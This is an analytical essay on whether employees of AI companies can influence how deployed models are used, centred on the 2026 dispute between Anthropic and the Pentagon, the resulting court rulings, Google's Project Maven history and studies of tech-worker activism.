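# Whether employees of AI companies can influence how the company's models are used after deployment

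## Who decides how a deployed AI model is used

In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at an all-hands meeting that "you do not get to make operational decisions" about what the US military does with the company's models. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, he added that the military would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

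OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company deploys a model by making it available to users or customers. It may offer the model as a product, let other firms build on it through a programming interface, or supply a copy that runs inside a customer's own systems. Military customers often want their own copy, and the company may then see nothing of what they do with it. The largest military customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which official texts of 2025 and 2026 call the Department of War.

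An operational decision is a customer's choice to use a model for a particular action, such as planning a specific strike. Terms of use are the general limits that a company sets beforehand, in a published policy or a contract. Altman was talking about operational decisions. His remark did not address who writes the terms of use, who trains the model or who acts when a customer breaks the rules, and employees have more influence over those matters. Some work on safety teams, which assess risk, write use rules, build safeguards or act on misuse. Very few employees have anything like a veto, meaning a recognised right to stop a use. Most can instead voice their views or do work that somebody else's decision depends on.

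### Six decisions between a model and its use

| Decision | Who formally decides | Where ordinary staff can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | The chief executive, under the board | Testing, risk reports, advice against release |
| Usage policy | Senior policy and legal staff, under the chief executive | Drafting rules, reporting cases that the rules miss |
| Contract terms | Company executives and the customer's officials, who must agree | Legal drafting, evidence on what the model does reliably |
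| Technical safeguards | Research and product executives, within what the customer accepts | Training refusals, building filters and monitoring |
| Enforcement against a customer | Policy, legal and safety managers, or the chief executive for a large customer | Finding misuse and reporting it upward |
| Operational decision | The customer | No formal entry |

The middle column shows how authority usually runs in a company, though firms differ in how much of it they delegate to safety teams. In a hypothetical example of the sequence, an analyst at a US defence agency has phone records and commercially bought location data for 4,000 people and asks a model to rank them by priority for surveillance.

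A government analyst can use a model only if a company has released one that suits the work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of how a military customer runs a commercial model. It records that US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. The version an agency uses affects what it can do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for public-health work. A tester who thinks a military version is unsafe can argue against it before release, but after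 that has to wait for the next version to make the argument.

Lin found that in January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The analyst's request therefore probably falls within the policy if the 4,000 people are foreign military officers, but probably not if they are residents of Ohio, although that depends on when a list counts as "mass" surveillance. Staff have to define that threshold, and a policy employee who gets a workable test into the text affects every later request of the same sort.

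A usage policy binds a government customer only to the extent that a contract includes it. The firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon on their own platforms had agreed to Anthropic's policy. A contract can instead include an all-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows. Under such a clause, the analyst's request depends only on whether the agency's lawyers think the ranking is lawful, not on the company's own view of mass surveillance. Senior people negotiate these terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. But Amodei based his proposals on how the models behave, including their edge cases and failure modes, which are normally found by researchers and testers who never meet the customer.

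The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around a deployed model: refusals trained into the model, filters and classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring. On the commercial Claude, some safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can intervene. Claude Gov has much more limited safeguards. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the analyst's request might score very high without anyone at the company learning of it. A trained refusal is part of the copy itself and works whether or not anyone is monitoring. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they have a fair chance of finding a refusal that obstructs their work before the analyst ever logs in.

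On an ordinary commercial service, staff who discover misuse can recommend that the company suspend the account. Inside the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot view prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model, which is why Judge Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit." If the model produced the ranking, staff would learn of it only if someone on the customer's side told them or the press reported it, and the remedy would be a complaint under the contract.

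Even asking how a model is used can hurt an AI company. An Anthropic executive once asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

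The analyst's agency makes the remaining operational decisions, which are whether to run the query and whether to put anyone under surveillance because of the answer. Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in such decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibited use. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The two descriptions are closer than they look, because a company that offers case-by-case exceptions loosens its rule but also ends up deciding individual cases. A commander with minutes to spare will notice the need for the company's decision more than the looser rule.

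### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For about two years, nobody at the Pentagon treated Anthropic's usage restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its personnel access to commercial models. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two red lines (uses that a company or its staff say they will not support): mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

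On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all contracts for AI services. In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "any lawful use" language into every such contract within 180 days, by 8 July. Hegseth set no deadline for contractors to accept the clause, though a vendor that refused it was unlikely to get new work. Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

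In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that he wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making a model reliably follow human intentions. A safety team that wants to test a separate military version, or argue for holding it back, has about a month to do so.

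Anthropic had a separate reason for each red line. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It argued that restricting surveillance to "lawful" uses would be a weak limit, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon objected on both authority and practicality. At a meeting on 24 February, by the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Michael made the practical objection in a November television interview, which Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced. He said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, but the Pentagon's suppliers are weapons developers. He has a point, because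 a restriction that the Pentagon accepts for itself can spread to every contractor that builds on the model.

When the February meeting ended, Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, or Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March,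 restricts the use of Anthropic's products in defence work. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new draft contract.

Meanwhile, other companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI made its deal within hours of both Trump's order and an all-hands meeting with its staff (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). By 3 March Altman was renegotiating the deal, which he called "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement by OpenAI that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous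 weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper that covers both of Anthropic's red lines, so the difference between the two companies must lie largely in how the clauses are worded and who interprets them. The Pentagon also planned to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

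### The court rulings and the position in December 2026

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March. The cases came out differently.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the company did not fit the statute at issue in her case, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's account of the danger had changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or switch it off around a military operation. A week later, when the court record contained evidence that the company had no way to do so, he wrote only about the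 risk in future model updates. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive and held that it includes training a model not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's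 good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

A trained refusal is the one safeguard that still works after the company has handed over a copy of the model and can no longer see how it is used. The majority treated that feature as grounds for excluding the supplier, which matters more for technical staff than anything in Lin's order. An engineer who builds a refusal into a military model can still affect what an analyst gets back, but the company's leaders now know that the Pentagon may respond by dropping the product, and they know roughly what that costs. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had written in alarm.

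The September ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still open two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they give the prediction some support.

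Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The military had still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC.

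The rest of the government has kept dealing with Anthropic, which the September ruling does not bar from civilian agencies. Since April, officials have worked with the company on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Michael himself has described Mythos as a separate matter. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that Anthropic and five other companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set dates for carrying out a voluntary safety accord.

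## How to tell whether staff changed a decision

It is hard to say how much employees influenced either Anthropic's refusal or OpenAI's deal. Amodei might have refused the Pentagon's terms whatever his staff thought. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal set off both dissent among employees and customer boycotts of ChatGPT. Either could have pushed Altman to renegotiate. Judging whether staff changed a decision requires separating their effect from other causes.

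### Being heard, having a veto and making a difference

Staff are heard when someone with authority listens to their objection before deciding, even if they have no veto. They change a decision when the company would have decided differently without them. A chief executive can listen sincerely and at length to objectors and still sign the contract unchanged. Employees can also change a decision without any formal rights, by frightening a company into dropping a contract. A veto makes no difference if the person who holds it would have approved everything anyway.

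The size of the difference matters too. Suppose employees petition against the contract under which the defence analyst would rank 4,000 people for surveillance. The petition could have any of four grades of effect.

| Grade | What happens after the petition |
|---|---|
| No visible effect | The company signs the contract as drafted and on schedule |
| Delay or added cost | The company signs three months late, or pays for an outside review first |
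| Changed wording | The contract gains a clause against mass surveillance of Americans |
| Changed outcome | The company refuses the contract, or the analyst can no longer get the ranking from its model |

The order is only rough, since a year's delay can matter more than a clause nobody can enforce. New wording changes the outcome only if the customer acts differently because of it. When the model runs inside the Pentagon's own systems, staff may never find out whether the customer did.

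Whatever the grade, it also matters whether the use stopped or only moved to another supplier. If the agency buys the same ranking from a competitor a month later, the employees have changed what their company does, but the 4,000 people are no better off. Some employees will think that worth achieving, because they did not want to build the ranking themselves. An employee who wanted to protect the people on the list has done so for only a month.

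### The counterfactual test

Under the counterfactual test, staff changed a decision if the company would have decided differently had they done nothing. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect, and dates are usually the easiest to get. If executives made a decision before they had any idea a petition was coming, the petition cannot have caused it. If a concession follows within weeks and meets the petition's specific demand, the petition probably contributed to it. The company's earlier plans also matter, because dropping a contract that executives expected to grow is a bigger change than dropping one they were already tired of.

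Leaders' stated reasons for a decision need more care, because admitting that they gave in to staff encourages the next petition. They therefore have a motive to say they would have done the same anyway, which makes a denial weak evidence and an admission fairly strong evidence. Organisers have a motive to claim credit, since a victory helps them recruit for the next campaign.

Bad press, unhappy customers, a court ruling or the money at stake may explain a decision as well as staff pressure does. But staff sometimes contribute to these causes. If employees leaked the story, the bad press is partly their doing, and treating it as a separate cause understates their influence. Comparing similar companies can help show which cause mattered. If a competitor faced the same customer and similar press but no staff revolt, and went ahead, the revolt looks more important. If the competitor also backed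 out, the cause was probably something both companies faced.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) draws on an archive of more than 300 collective actions by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. The archive includes only actions that news publications reported, mostly in English. A small petition that management ignores is unlikely to appear in it, so the public record probably makes petitions look more effective than they are.

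The record understates anticipatory influence, which occurs when leaders shape a decision in advance because they expect staff to react. If an executive never proposes a contract because the researchers would quit, there is no petition, resignation or news story to find. Internal emails or later testimony sometimes reveal such cases, but there is no good way to count them. A grade of "no visible effect" therefore means that no evidence of influence was found, and staff may still have had some.

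### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google won a share of the work that September through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and kept quiet about it. Employees leaked information about the project to the press, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), and signed an open letter against it after the first articles appeared in March 2018.

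By mid-April the letter had more than 3,000 signatures. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a town hall that the company was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without any, Fortune (2018) reported, citing Defense One. Over the following weeks, the letter passed 4,000 signatures, nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

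If nobody had objected, Google would very probably have renewed its Maven contract. Maven was part of Greene's major push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The day before Google announced its decision, The Intercept (2018) revealed that executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google therefore had a financial reason to renew, and no court forced it to stop.

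Greene explained the decision by saying that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). That is an admission, though "backlash" could mean the press and academics as well as the staff. The New York Times article *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported more specifically that Google hoped to head off a rebellion by its employees. Employees had also helped to start the press coverage, so they deserve some of the credit for any effect it had.

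The comparison with other companies supports the same conclusion, though imperfectly. Microsoft was also among the firms the Maven team enlisted early on, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. They had the same customer and faced the same public argument about military AI, but the leaks and the Maven petition had put the pressure on Google. Overall, there is good evidence that staff changed Google's renewal decision.

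Google's staff changed less than some of them thought. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reports that on the afternoon Google announced it would not renew its Maven contract, organisers emailed the signatories that "today was big" and that Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts. The Intercept's sources said the same day that Google had made no commitment to forgo other military AI contracts. The existing contract ran its full term, and Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended.

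#### The 2018 principles

A week after the announcement, Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

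The wording changed, but staff deserve only part of the credit. Google had been working on a patchwork of policies on these questions for years, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, so it might have published some set of principles without Maven. The ban on weapons is easier to trace to the employees, whose letter said that Google should not be in the business of war. Greene's promise in April, made while employees were still signing the letter, also suggests that they at least sped up the change.

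Google kept some role in Maven under the new wording. In March 2019 Kent Walker, the company's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology firm would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new firm. Nine months after the pledge, Google's reviewers therefore saw no conflict between the principles and renting out computers for the project that had prompted them. The text gave them some basis for this, since one factor it lists to weigh is whether Google is supplying general-purpose tools or custom ones.

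Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018. If its leaders did so partly to avoid another staff protest like the one over Project Maven, employees influenced that decision too, and the prospect of protest may have mattered more than their victory over Maven.

#### Whether the use stopped or moved

After Google's contract ended, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms with a different company maintaining them, according to Kraus. The petition had not stopped that use, which lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought that second company and ended its Maven work.

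Microsoft and Amazon won subcontracts worth about $50 million through ECS Federal, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*. Those subcontracts do not mention Maven by name, though others under the same ECS deal do. Palantir, a data analytics company, became the project's main industry partner, and its contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions the common claim that Palantir "took over" from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft still do on the project. Whichever company replaced Google, Maven continued, and the military used Palantir's Maven software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours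 of the Iran war.

Google's departure may have slowed the project down. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for a delay in putting AI on drone feeds, and said that without the delay, the ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived. If this is right, the protest did more than change the supplier, and the delay led to deaths. The claim deserves a serious answer from anyone who counts Maven as a victory, but it comes from someone with a stake in the project, and Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. Its early detections were also wrong more than half the time, so it is far from certain that faster adoption would have prevented the strike. For the military's use of AI on drone footage, the evidence could support a grade of "delay" at most, and it does not establish that a delay occurred.

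#### The end of the pledges

In February 2025 Google removed the section containing its pledges on weapons and surveillance, the two of its four 2018 exclusions that responded most directly to the Maven protest. Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that the company replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The other two exclusions remain in a weaker form, since Google still says it will weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with international law and human rights.

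In Google's *Responsible AI*, the company's leaders cited global competition and their belief that democracies should lead in AI. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, also argued that several frontier models were now widely available and that US technology companies had a duty to help defend the country. The availability argument has some force, since the Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven. It is a weaker reason to delete a pledge about Google's own conduct, because that pledge never depended on what competitors did.

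The changed wording had lasted less than seven years. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, despite a letter of protest from hundreds of employees. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had reduced employees' leverage and that Google had responded to the 2018 protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Leaders who expect a protest can make it harder to organise instead of giving way to it.

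### What studies of worker activism found

Researchers at first drew optimistic lessons from Maven. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and credited their successes to a shared culture and to the scarcity of AI specialists, whom companies could not easily replace. An appendix describes employees, management and the government as three "veto players" in the American debate over military AI, meaning that a change requires the agreement of each, whether or not they have a recognised right to refuse. Belfield thought this was broadly likely to continue, but warned that a larger supply of talent or an accommodation with the Pentagon could weaken employees' position. Google's 2026 agreement suggests that the company no longer needs its employees' consent for broad military use. In 2018 they had bargaining power, which, unlike a formal right,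 a company can outlast.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan counted the actions in an archive of worker activism, whereas Belfield worked from chosen examples. Each of the 300-odd actions in the archive involved at least two current or recent technology workers, a cause that mattered to a wider public and some attempt to take it beyond the group. Twenty-five involved AI, and ten of those were protests against specific corporate contracts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide the handling of a reported harm into identification, a governance decision and a response, and find that management typically controls the governance decision. They use the archive to explain why workers turn to collective action, so it does not show how often those workers win.

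Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, looked at results more directly. They narrowed 87 candidate cases to 43, in which students, patients and residents as well as employees had challenged an AI system or its owner. One researcher coded every case for who acted, what they contested, how the institution responded and what resulted, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, more than a quarter of the sample, mainly because they had found evidence that the first coder lacked. Anyone who judges a campaign from two or three news articles should therefore worry about missing evidence. Counting the wins among the 43 would not give a success rate either, because the team picked well-documented cases for variety and stopped adding them once further cases added no new insights.

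The comparisons between cases are more useful. Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate and easy to trace to an institution, and the institution could switch to an alternative with little sacrifice. Campaigns tended to stall when the harm still lay in the future and the demand threatened something the institution valued highly. Pi and colleagues put the protests against Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, in that group. The contract bars Google from withdrawing its services, and they think this made the protests ineffective.

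Much of the harm that Maven's opponents feared was also in the future, so timing alone cannot explain why the Maven campaign won and the Nimbus campaign did not. The difference in contracts probably explains more. Google could leave Maven by letting a small contract expire, but leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking a binding one. The renewal date may be the most useful thing for employees considering a campaign to find out.

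For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. They report that retaliation, including firings and mass layoffs, has become more common. They recruited largely through organisers' own networks, so they probably missed many people who had tried organising once and given up. They also withheld some results that employers could use against unions.

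In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in a regression analysis that when technology workers campaign on social issues, labour activism over matters such as pay becomes more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They attribute this to the first campaign building solidarity among participants and bringing them into conflict with management. A petition that fails to change a contract may still leave employees readier to organise, and an observer who judges it within a few weeks will miss that effect.

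## What leaders have told staff about operational decisions, and whether the argument holds

When employees object to a military contract, their leaders can answer that the decision belongs to somebody else. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave some version of that answer in 2026, and Altman publicly defended it on democratic grounds. His argument is partly right, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than "staff should have no say".

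### Altman's all-hands meeting of 3 March 2026

Altman held the meeting four days after OpenAI announced that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks. It was employees' first chance to question him since the deal. OpenAI declined to comment on the meeting, so the public knows about it only through leaks. The Bloomberg report that NDTV carried relies on one unnamed person. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, published by The Pulse of NH, gives the account of an ABC News source. According to TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes it clear to employees at Townhall*, CNBC reviewed a partial transcript. These accounts match closely, so Altman probably said what they report, but they leave out the questions he was answering.

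ABC and CNBC both reported a second, blunter remark by Altman. He said staff might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." US forces had captured Venezuela's president in a raid, and the strikes on Iran had begun within hours of OpenAI's deal.

Altman also described what control OpenAI would keep. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), which draws on CNBC's report, says that the military would take the company's technical advice and let it build its own safety framework, but Hegseth would have final control of operations. Altman hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he added that agencies could not force a model to perform a task it refuses.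 He had made the same promise at an all-hands on 27 February, a few hours before he announced the deal. Goldman reports that he also told staff at that meeting that OpenAI would choose which models to deploy, and would keep them in the cloud and off "edge systems", which can include aircraft and drones.

Reports differ over whom Altman meant by "you". TelecomLive's headline took it to mean employees, although the article explained that the company does not get a vote. Bloomberg and ABC took it to mean the company. In the line about operational decisions, "you" more likely means the company, because Altman was passing on what the Pentagon had told OpenAI. The line about Iran and Venezuela sounds more like an answer to individual employees with political opinions.

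Staff have no say on either reading of Altman's statement, but for different reasons. He may have meant that no company should choose among military operations, in which case he has no more right to choose than his engineers do. If he meant that engineers should not overrule their chief executive, his reason has little to do with democracy and would apply equally to an ordinary commercial contract.

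### Where Anthropic, the Pentagon and Google stand

Anthropic had accepted the same division of labour five days earlier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and that the Pentagon was entitled to choose contractors closer to its own views. In a statement the next week, Anthropic repeated that no private company should be involved in operational decisions.

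Amodei still kept his two red lines, because he saw a difference between choosing among operations and setting limits in advance that apply to all of them.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, did not accept that distinction. He wrote in a post that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it makes operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). But in the same post he asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which is a demand about terms of use, so he was treating a standing limit as interference in operations. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), other officials had a more practical worry that Anthropic might raise questions about a use "at critical junctures", which the company denied it would do.

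Altman's position is somewhere between the two. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that, on the morning of the deal, he said companies should work with the military as long as it respected legal protections and "the few red lines" OpenAI shared with Anthropic. He later said that OpenAI was comfortable citing existing laws in its contract, whereas Anthropic seemed more focused on specific prohibitions. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". Judge Lin later found no evidence that Anthropic had sought operational control beyond its usage policy. Both chief executives therefore leave decisions about individual operations to the government, but they disagree about whether a company should insist on a general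 limit that is stricter than the law.

Google's leaders told their staff much less. The company signed its Pentagon deal in late April. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the closest thing to an announcement was a note from Kent Walker in a routine newsletter, saying that Google strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". Walker did not mention a deal. The contract gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". After the news broke, staff received a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan.

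Walker's appeal to consensus is weak. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had blacklisted the one large supplier that refused its terms, and agreement under that kind of threat is poor evidence that the terms are right.

Hassabis had given staff better reasons. At a Google DeepMind town hall in January, he defended working with elected governments, for example on cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*. A year earlier, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he had said that he opposed lethal autonomous weapons and was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through hard cases. But a committee can review a contract before Google signs it, not the operations that follow, because Google may never hear about them.

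One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and had urged employees to trust leadership to make the right call. Employees who followed that advice took no action during the months when the terms were still open.

### The argument from democratic accountability

Altman gave the fullest version of his argument in a public question session on X, the weekend after the deal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports his surprise that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer, at least in theory, to Congress and the voters. Altman said that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as though they were more powerful than the government. He did not set the argument out in steps, but applied to staff it runs roughly as follows:

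1. Officials who answer to voters should direct the use of military force.
2. A supplier that picks which operations its product may serve puts its private judgement in place of theirs.
3. Employees answer to the public even less than their company's executives do.
4. Therefore, employees should not decide operations.

#### Do officials answer to voters?

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that elected officials should direct military force. It is less clear how far they answer to voters for their use of AI, because voters cannot reward or punish decisions they never learn about. When ABC asked about reports that the military had used Claude in Iran, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. OpenAI has said that government rules stop it from publishing its full contract because the contract covers a classified system.

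The law has gaps too. Parnell has said publicly that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, but Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data into an AI system can be lawful even when it amounts in practice to mass surveillance. An analyst who uses purchased location data to rank 4,000 residents of Ohio may therefore break no law. The military lawyers who help decide what is lawful also serve under Hegseth. In February 2025 he fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation, and said that he did not want lawyers who try to be "roadblocks".

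None of this gives authority to AI companies. A classified operation is about as hidden from OpenAI's engineers as from voters, and an engineer who has not seen the intelligence cannot judge the operation well. The obvious remedy is legislation, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called for during the dispute.

The gaps do mean that something can be lawful without the public having approved it. Elected officials also disagree with one another. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the purchase of Americans' data. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said the government should listen when a company turns down business for fear of the consequences. A company that refuses to analyse purchased data is therefore at odds with the current administration but not clearly with voters.

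The argument also does not cover people who cannot vote in American elections. On 27 February OpenAI's leaders told staff that foreign surveillance had been the most difficult part of the deal for them, though they seemed to accept that national security officers cannot do their jobs without it. People in Tehran cannot hold Hegseth to account by voting, and neither can many employees of Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Accountability to American voters therefore gives a British engineer less reason to defer than it gives an American, although letting British engineers veto a use would not give people in Tehran a vote either.

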